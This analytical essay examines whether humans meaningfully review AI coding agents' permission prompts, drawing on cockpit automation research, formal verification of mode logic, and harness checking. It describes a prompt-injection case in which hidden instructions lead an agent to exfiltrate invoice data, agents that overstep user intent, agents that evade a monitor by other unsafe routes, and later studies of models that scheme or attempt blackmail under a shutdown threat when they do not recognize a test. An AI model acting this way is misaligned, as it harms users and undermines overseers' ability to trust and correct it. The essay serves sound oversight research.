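Under management by consent, the machine waits for approval before it acts, so the supervisor does not have to decide when to step in. Sarter and Woods considered this approach in 1993 as a remedy for lost mode awareness. They reasoned that if every member of the team, human and machine, had to agree to each input, the crew would have a better record of what had been entered and could better predict what the automation would do. But they doubted that the approach made sense, because automation is supposed to reduce people's work, and making everyone check everything seemed "counterproductive".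 Their objection was about effort and did not address whether people who do check will find the mistakes.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents, responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control) and deciding whether to let the automation carry out what it proposed. Every descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals, and in others the clearance was sound but the automation was going to implement it inappropriately. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the display, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes as either graphic or text.

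The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed actions. They did worse when the fault lay in the implementation, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

An example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the U.S. Air Force, suggests why. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions on the planned descent, because a different approach may make them obsolete. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. A pilot who checks whether the computer has accepted the new runway will see that it has, and will have no particular reason to check anything else. Olson and Sarter attribute their pilots' difficulties to a combination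 of poor feedback from the automation and trouble forming expectations of what it would do.

Automation that prepares an action for approval can also leave the pilot knowing less about the situation. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed instead, they were slow to correct it or looked for a fault in the autopilot.

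High trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were each associated with poorer detection, according to Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, which Sarter supervised.

Coding agents also do more than their users expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case based on the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who asked for a cleanup expects a delete command and could easily approve this one without noticing which branches it covers.

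### What an approval rate shows

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier post had put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if that many were harmless.

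Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. This suggests that they read plans more critically than individual commands, though they may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. Few programmers have such a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. We therefore can't infer from the rejection rate whether users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

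Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point used bypass permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass permissions. Many users had already given up at least part of management by consent, as one would expect from Sarter and Woods's objection. Someone who works in bypass permissions has no review to lose, so auto mode can improve safety for them even if a careful human reviewer would do better.

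### One dangerous command among many prompts

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and answered prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but they didn't know what was being tested.

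People refused only 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the classifier stopped and how many only the person stopped, so the numbers that both stopped and neither stopped can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
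| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6 percent), compared with 937 (89.0 percent) for the classifier alone and 13.6 percent for the person alone. Adding the person to the classifier therefore raises the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points, and requires the person to answer every prompt.

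The person was also a poor backup for the classifier's mistakes. If the testers had been as good at stopping the 116 commands that the classifier missed as they were overall, they would have refused about 16:

116 × 143/1,053 ≈ 15.8

They refused six. People apparently tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands looked more ordinary. But six is a small number, and if several testers saw the same command, one or two difficult commands could account for much of the difference.

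The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the old finding that people cannot stay attentive to rare events for long. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Unless the vendor chose at random when to plant the command, fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

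### What the experiment leaves out

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that it can safely run for longer without supervision. In the same announcement, Anthropic promotes auto mode by reporting that business customers who use it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. This interest is a good reason for an outside group to repeat the experiment, but it hardly justifies dismissing a gap as large as 143 against 937. The gap could still be much smaller with other people or other commands.

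The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer who could lose a real database would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which gave them a reason to be careful that a developer working alone doesn't have.

The choice of commands matters more. The planted commands were clearly dangerous in any project. An agent's real mistakes are often dangerous only because the user did not want that particular action, as with the deleted branches. In its earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

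Users know what they meant by "clean up old branches," but the classifier has to infer it from their messages. The paid testers lacked this advantage because the projects weren't theirs, so the experiment didn't test the kind of judgment at which people should be best. The 52 real cases can't make up for this, because Anthropic chose them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. They leave out any mistake that nobody noticed.

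Anthropic acknowledged in the earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. Its August announcement still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long, but it cannot show how well people review when they try to be careful.

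Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

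This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, the rate of harm across all sessions would be higher in auto mode, since 3 × 2.4 is more than 6.3. Because a model did the grading, it may have underrated the same kinds of harm that the classifier tends to let through.

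### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action to intervening only when they see a need. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

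The figures may mean that experienced users still supervise but have stopped checking every step. The figures are also compatible with less attentive supervision. Users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt to stop an action, whereas those who approve each action can refuse it. Turns without prompts may also contain more actions, and so more occasions for interrupting. Less watchful users could therefore still interrupt a larger share of turns. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted in time, which was the difficulty for the controllers in the study by Dekker and Woods.

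In auto mode, the classifier does the job of Taylor's assistant, and the harness asks the user only in some cases, such as when repeated blocks make it fall back to manual approval. Most of these requests may still be false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, if an agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier stops nine of the ten, it will also block about 400 harmless actions. Most of these blocks never reach the user, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. But if a similar proportion of the blocks that do reach the user are false alarms, the user could get into the habit of approving those actions too.

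### Showing the consequence of an action

Even a careful user will miss a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

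Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that connects these steps. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The user can open the events behind this statement, which come from the software's own record of what the agent did, never from the agent's description. Auto mode's classifier similarly receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic left out to keep the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision.

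The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
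| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

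Participants with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe, which should have kept them alert. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. They refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while participants with the ordinary prompt refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. The people and tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap fits the idea that people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. A better prompt might therefore lose much of its advantage in daily use, where unsafe requests are rarer.

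The software behind the prompt can also block actions without asking a person. In a separate test with two small language models, it cut the runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should decide the cases it can and refer those with missing evidence to people. Their test assumed a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions, which many real tools do not supply.

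### Approval without the means to judge

A user who approves a harmful action may get the blame for it. In the Data & Society report *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies often rely on users to keep a system safe without giving them the means to do so. To intervene in time, a user has to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Makers of agents often provide a button for intervening but neglect these other needs, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

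Passi and Singh warn that such users become "moral crumple zones," a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The term describes people who absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were in a similar position, since they had formally agreed to actions whose effects they had not understood.

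Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, the answer was close enough to pass the test, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. Approving each command would probably not have exposed the shortcut, because opening a data file and calculating an average are both reasonable steps.

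This fieldwork took place in one laboratory, where scientists mostly examined the agents' work after it was finished. It illustrates why an approval can be empty but does not measure how often this happens. Samir Passi also co-authored two works discussed earlier, the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so the three are not independent support for the same view. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on how often approvals are empty. If an employer knows that people stop only a small share of dangerous commands, it cannot reasonably treat an employee's click as proof of careful review.

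Passi and Singh want to keep approvals. They want makers to put them where a person can still change the outcome, and employers to give reviewers the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

### How large a decision to review

Single commands are usually too small a unit to review well, because there are too many of them, nearly all are harmless, and one may be dangerous because of something that happened several steps earlier. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time with the ordinary prompt was 16 seconds. At that rate, 100 approvals a day would take about 27 minutes. With the consequence prompt, they would take 55 minutes, which few users would tolerate.

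Users can take plans more seriously than individual actions because plans concern their goals and come up less often. Reviewing a plan is a good time to correct a misunderstanding, but the user approves it before the agent has discovered what the work involves. For example, a plan to tidy a repository may leave out a shared server that the work affects.

The evidence favors asking the user to approve actions that have a lasting effect outside the agent's workspace, such as sending a file, deleting shared data or making a payment. The user can judge whether these actions match what they wanted. With ten such decisions a day, the consequence prompt takes less than six minutes in total. Software would have to check the remaining actions, and the user usually wouldn't see its mistakes until later.

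No experiment has yet shown that people review decisions of this size well in ordinary work. In a fair test, developers would use an agent on their own projects for several weeks, and researchers would occasionally plant an unwanted but harmless effect. One group would approve commands, another plans and a third consequences, and the researchers would compare how many planted effects each group caught.

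The cockpit evidence suggests that asking for approval only of large decisions is not enough. A clearance is a fairly large decision, and a crew receives only a limited number during a descent. Pilots in Olson and Sarter's study still missed conflicts, especially when the automation did something extra. A prompt for a consequential action therefore needs to show any effect the user did not ask for, such as the altitude restrictions that a runway change will remove.

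## Mode logic that can be checked, and learned behavior that cannot

To warn pilots that changing the runway will delete altitude restrictions, a designer must know that it will. An airliner's designers can find this in the mode logic, the specified rules that define which modes exist and what causes each change between them. Engineers can also have a computer search those rules for situations in which a pilot would probably expect the wrong thing, but nobody has written such rules for a language model.

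### Two machines that receive the same events

A finite-state machine describes a system that has a limited number of states. It lists the states, the events that can occur, and the transitions, which give the next state for each combination of state and event. If the system is in state *s* and event *e* occurs, the next state is

*s*′ = *δ*(*s*, *e*)

where *δ* stands for the table of transitions. A lamp with a push-button has two states, one event and two transitions.

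Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, apply this to both the automation and the pilot. Mode confusion arises when the automation's mode doesn't match the mental model that guides the pilot. If both are finite-state machines, the comparison becomes exact. The machine model describes what the automation does, and the user model, which is usually smaller, describes what the person believes it does. Both start together and receive the same events. Mode confusion is possible if some sequence of events leads the machine to a state *s* and the user model to a state *u* where

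what the machine does in *s* ≠ what the user expects in *u*

The definition covers any such situation that can be reached, however unlikely, including those in which no harm has occurred yet. The mismatch becomes a mode error only when the person acts on the wrong belief or fails to act because of it.

### A cruise control with five states

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyze an incident that happened to Degani. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal and let the car slow on the ramp. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again. He lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

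The machine model has five states.

| Machine state | Who controls the speed | What leads out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver | Turning it on → 2 |
| 2. On, no speed stored | Driver | "Set speed" button → 5 |
| 3. Speed stored, disengaged | Driver | "Resume" button → 5 |
| 4. Engaged, driver overriding | Driver | Speed falls to the stored speed → 5; brake → 3 |
| 5. Engaged and active | Cruise control | Gas pedal → 4; brake → 3 |

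Turning the system off returns it to state 1 from any other state. The only transition that happens without the driver acting at that moment is the one from state 4 to state 5, when the speed falls.

The user model is that of a hypothetical driver who believes that pressing either pedal hands over control until somebody presses "resume." The belief is natural because it is true of the brake. It merges states 3 and 4 into one, "driver has taken over," so the user model has four states. The next table runs both models through the events of that night.

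| Event | Machine model | User model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1. Off | Off |
| Driver turns the system on | 2. On, no speed stored | On, no speed stored |
| Driver presses "set speed" at 40 | 5. Engaged and active | Cruise control active |
| Driver presses the gas pedal to reach 60 | 4. Engaged, driver overriding | Driver has taken over |
| Driver releases the pedal and the speed falls to 40 | 5. Engaged and active | Driver has taken over |

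In the last row the machine holds the car at 40, while the driver expects it to keep slowing down. The two models already differed in the row before, but with no visible effect.

Degani's problem was that he forgot the setting, not that he believed a wrong rule. Andre and Degani show that even a perfect mental model wouldn't have helped him. The controls looked the same in states 2 and 4, and the car had no light to show that the cruise control was engaged. A driver who knew all five states but didn't remember what had happened ten miles earlier could not tell whether releasing the pedal would cause a steady slowdown or a jolt.

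Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann later developed a general procedure for such comparisons. It runs the two models in step and flags every reachable mismatch, including events that the machine responds to but the user model lacks. They also worked out how to calculate the smallest adequate user model. In essence, the method groups states by the distinction that matters to the user, then splits any group whose states react differently to the same event.

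The cruise control's states start in two groups according to who controls the speed, with states 1 to 4 in one and state 5 in the other. State 4 has to leave the first group because it is the only state there in which falling speed activates the cruise control. State 3 leaves because "resume" works there, and state 2 because "set speed" works there but not in state 1. No two states can be merged, so a driver who wants to predict every change of control needs to know all five and be able to tell them apart from the display or from memory.

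### Letting a computer try every sequence

A cruise control's mode logic is small enough to check by hand, but an autopilot's has too many combinations for that. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) automates the check and demonstrates the method on a flaw that had appeared in a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews.

An MD-88 crew had to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude, which armed the autopilot to stop there. Close to 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to a capture mode that smooths the end of the climb, and at the same moment it disarmed the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which took the autopilot out of capture mode and left nothing to end the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."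 The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign of danger had been that the letters ALT disappeared from the annunciator.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: its vertical mode, which had four possible values, and whether the stop was armed. A third variable, with two values, represented the pilot, who believes that an armed stop stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Together they allow at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. A program called Murφ then tried the possible events in every order, recording each new combination, until it found a mismatch between the autopilot and the pilot's belief or ran out of combinations. This exhaustive search is called model checking. After 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz computer, the program printed the three events that led to the crew's problem: the pilot arms the stop, the aircraft gets close to the altitude,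 and the pilot selects vertical speed.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same flaw by reading a formal description of the autopilot. They had proposed a repair but warned that it might interfere with other functions. When Rushby entered the repair, the program showed where it did. Holding the current altitude now disarmed the stop, which created a new mismatch. He changed that, and the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the arming button a second time near the target, the stop was disarmed but the aircraft still leveled off. After one more change, the program checked all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

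Rushby also used the program to test a display. He added a pilot who sometimes forgets whether the stop is armed, and a light that shows whether it is. When this pilot checked the light before each action, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise in the remaining design.

The search needed so few states because Rushby left most of the aircraft out of his model. Altitude can take thousands of values, but the mode logic depends only on whether the aircraft is close to the target altitude or has reached it, so he reduced altitude to those two events. He also let them occur in physically impossible orders, such as getting close several times in a row. If the program finds no mismatch in any of these sequences, there is none in the subset that can really happen.

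A result of this kind is only as good as the descriptions behind it. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of such work by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, notes that the proofs concern "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. His method also can't detect problems that arise when a pilot has the right mental model but is too busy to use it. Simulator tests with pilots can reveal such problems, though they cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

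### Nobody has grouped the contexts

In a narrow sense, a language model has a transition rule too. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, determine how likely each possible next token is for a given context. The software around the model picks the next token, often at random from the likely ones, adds it to the context, and runs the calculation again.

The number of possible contexts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens can take

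100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

different forms. For a context of 200,000 tokens, the number has a million zeros.

Flight software also has far too many states to list, so size alone doesn't explain why learned behavior can't be checked. A computer that stores 1,000 numbers of 64 bits each can be in 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁹²⁶⁶, many more than the short context above. Engineers can still analyze flight software because its designers decided which differences matter. One written condition can sort a huge number of states into two groups. During takeoff, the 737-300's autothrottle rule changes only at 64 knots, so the autothrottle treats 10 knots and 60 knots alike.

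Engineers have methods for checking systems whose transitions are random but have known probabilities, so randomness isn't the main obstacle. These methods also need a list of the system's states.

No specification lists which contexts a language model will treat alike. Engineers can run the model on any one context, but they can't tell from the result how far they can change the wording before the behavior changes. Training may well have produced groupings of contexts, and there is evidence that models' behavior shifts in ways that resemble modes. But people have to discover these groupings from outside, and they can't look up whether they have found them all.

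A more theoretical argument reaches a similar conclusion but proves less than it seems to. *SoK* (2025) contains a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always respect a fixed set of permissions. The proof constructs an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and carries out a forbidden deletion only if the program finishes. Predicting the deletion would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

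The same limit applies to ordinary programs, so it does not explain why flight software is easier to check. Engineers avoid it by writing programs they can analyze. A harness can also block the deletion without predicting whether the agent will request it.

### Displays, training and tests without a list

A mode annunciator needs a fixed set of labels. Claude Code can show "auto mode on" because the harness stores that value, but the language model stores no value for whether it will treat the next request as a question or as an order to start editing. A display could only estimate this from the model's behavior, and its designers couldn't know which conditions they had left out.

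Teaching people to use an agent has the same problem. An instructor can describe the agent's tendencies, such as changing more files than necessary, but has no transition table for predicting when they will appear.

Engineers also learn less from testing a language model. If they know that the autothrottle's rule changes only at 64 knots, they can use tests of aborted takeoffs at 40 and 80 knots to predict its behavior at every other speed. An agent that handles a request correctly may fail when the same request is worded differently. Even thousands of tests cover only a sample of the contexts the agent may encounter, and engineers have no equivalent of the exhaustive search that checks every state of the mode logic.

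*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. None demonstrated model checking on tasks of realistic length, which can involve hundreds of actions. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, worked only where someone had laid out a finite workflow in advance. Most agents decide their next step as they go.

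### Checking the harness around the model

These limits apply to the learned model, but the harness has states, events and transitions that its makers wrote. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that every description of a harness name the active permission mode, the rules in force and what enforces them. Its example, a hypothetical Claude Code configuration, lists five modes and omits auto mode, so a written list is useful only if it matches the version in use.

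Engineers can check a harness without predicting the language model's behavior by treating every request it could make as a possible event, much as Rushby allowed impossible sequences of flight events. If the harness blocks a forbidden action for every possible request, it also blocks that action for the requests the model actually makes.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness from Amazon written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The paper assumes that an attacker has hijacked the model through a web page or a file and that the model will attempt whatever the text tells it to do. One theorem guarantees that, under the default settings, every call to a tool goes through review if the tool's effects are irreversible and not confined in advance to approved targets. Another guarantees that an agent never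 gives a helper agent more authority than it has itself.

If a programmer changes the harness in a way that breaks one of these proofs, the software no longer builds. But Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only individual checks, and that the claim that the checks work together rests on argument. They also acknowledge that the checks limit what a tool call can do without showing that the model should have made it, so an agent can still surprise its user with a permitted action.

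Claude Code's fallback from auto mode to manual approval would also be easy to model. It happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so there are at most 3 × 20 = 60 combinations of the two counts before the fallback. The model would need to include background helper agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that these helpers keep their own counts and that the harness turns their requests for approval into refusals. A user who knows only how the main agent behaves could wrongly predict what happens when a helper makes the same request.

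The classifier in auto mode is a learned model, so the checker would have to allow for either verdict on every action. The checker could prove that the harness stops to ask after the third block in a row, but not that the classifier will block a dangerous command. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), that classifier may approve scheduled jobs in place of a person, and those jobs can access all of a user's connected accounts.

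Researchers have applied similar tools to other parts of agent software. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflows whose possible steps developers have laid out as a graph. Of 18 selected workflows, five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten lacked a human approval step that the policy required. The check took less than a second even for a graph of 5,000 nodes. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such defects are, but it shows that developers can find them before the agent runs.

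*AgentRFC* (2026) applies model checking to protocols, the rules by which agents communicate. When the checker finds a sequence of events that breaks a security rule, a second program replays the sequence against the real software. This addresses the doubt Rushby had about his autopilot, since a fault that exists only in the description of the protocol will not appear in the replay, but the replay can't reveal faults that the description leaves out.

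Rushby also suggested turning an operating manual into a finite-state machine and comparing it with the actual system. Harness documentation would suit this well, because passages such as Claude Code's rules for Shift+Tab are already close to a transition table.

### Rules for what an agent does over a whole task

Some researchers try to extend such checks from single actions to the order in which an agent takes them. A rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening their records. Agent-C, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, enforces such rules while the model generates its output. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because the system steered the model toward a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one.

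Blocking alone can work much worse. In another study in the review, a monitor stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak, and this result comes from a single study. Still, it illustrates how a task can go badly even when the rule applied to each action is correct.

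Someone also has to write the rules. *FAVA* (2026) has a language model translate a request in ordinary language into a structured set of permissions, which a solver checks mathematically. The solver's answer is reliable only if the translation is. On a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output had valid syntax in 96.1 percent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. Writing permissions is a different task, and newer models may do better, but if the translation is wrong, the proof could give a user more confidence in the wrong rule than they would have had without it.

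### Pilots with incomplete knowledge

Pilots don't know the full logic of their aircraft either. In their simulator study, Sarter and Woods found many gaps in pilots' knowledge of the 737-300, yet pilots had been flying it safely for years. Rushby recommends leaving details out of a mental model if the pilot can operate the system without them. On this view, someone using an agent also needs only a rough idea of how the agent behaves.

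This is a good argument against requiring users to understand everything, but it leaves out what others can do with the full logic. An engineer can use it to check which details a pilot can safely ignore. The driver who treated both pedals alike had missed something important, and comparing the two models showed exactly what. After the simulator flight, an instructor could look up the right answer and correct the pilot. When a user and an agent's maker disagree about what the agent will do in an unusual situation, they have no specification to settle it and can only test the agent in that situation, preferably many times.

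Written logic doesn't help if the people who need it never receive it, as the 737 Max showed. Boeing could have fixed that by disclosing the rule, but the maker of a language model has no table of rules to disclose.

### Groupings found by experiment

Researchers may find useful states in a language model by observing it, even if nobody specified them. ProbGuard, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, turns records of an agent's past runs into a Markov chain, a finite-state machine in which each transition has a probability. During a new run, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state and can intervene early. It reduced unsafe behavior by about 65 percent in simulated household agents. In tests with self-driving software, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. AgentGuard, a related system, keeps updating its probabilistic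 model while the agent runs.

Such a model describes the agent together with its tasks and surroundings, so it may no longer fit when any of them changes. It also needs a lot of data about each state. To estimate the probability of one transition to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires

*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

independent observations of the agent in that state. If the state occurs once in every 1,000 runs, that means about 738,000 runs. Common situations are therefore fairly easy to map. Rare ones are not, and the pilots' experience suggests that people's expectations are most often wrong in rare situations.

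An approximate grouping can still help researchers find surprises. Rushby's user model was also a guess about what pilots believe, and he used it to find three real mismatches in his descriptions of the autopilot. Researchers could compare an estimated model of an agent with what its users expect, then test each predicted mismatch on the agent itself. Mismatches that recur would be worth teaching to users, even though no search could show that the list was complete.

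## Shifts of behavior inside a learned model

An estimated map of an agent's states is worth drawing only if the agent's behavior falls into groups. Four criteria help decide whether a shift in a language model's behavior resembles a mode change. The model must respond to the same request in a systematically different way, the difference must last for a time instead of varying from one answer to the next, something identifiable must trigger the shift, and an observer must be able to detect it.

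These criteria are much less strict than mode logic, because nobody has to have specified the states in advance. Unlike the other criteria, detection isn't needed for something to be a mode, but a display can't show a mode that nobody can detect.

### Recognizing a test

Some models behave differently when their reasoning or internal activity shows that they have classified a situation as a test. The best-known figures come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers put models in situations where lying or sabotage would help them reach a goal. They also trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to follow written rules against such covert actions, then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

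The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the share of runs in which o3's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, so some of the improvement may have come from o3 recognizing the tests. That share rose more in a separate experimental training run for capability, with no safety training, from 2.0 percent in an early version of the model to 20.6 percent in a late one.

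The 20.6 percent measures what the model wrote, not how often its behavior changed. The researchers ran counterfactual tests on o3 and found that such reasoning does reduce covert actions. But the effect was inconsistent. Models often misjudged the purpose of an evaluation, and sometimes they judged it correctly and took the covert action anyway. OpenAI has since reported that reasoning of this kind also increased during capability training in models newer than o3. Outside researchers can't always check for it, because they often see only summaries of a model's reasoning or none at all. *Propensity Inference* (2026), for instance, had to limit its count of such remarks to models whose reasoning was consistently available.

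Gurnee and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the request constant and changing only the state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that discovers an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, then repeated the runs while removing the components of the model's internal activity associated with words such as "fake," "fictional" and "benchmark." The model received the same text in both sets of runs.

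With those components removed, the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180. In the other 167 runs the model did not attempt blackmail, usually because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong in any case. This meets the first criterion, but more weakly than a cockpit mode would, because the state changed the odds of a response without determining it.

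Other research has found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. How much recognizing a test changes behavior therefore seems to depend on the model and the situation.

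Prompts that read like tests are part of what triggers a model's test awareness. When Gurnee and colleagues rewrote test prompts to read like ordinary use, an internal measure of this awareness fell on all eleven sets of tests, and significantly on eight. It is much less clear how long the awareness lasts, because these experiments compare whole runs or single prompts and do not measure the model after the suspicious details are gone.

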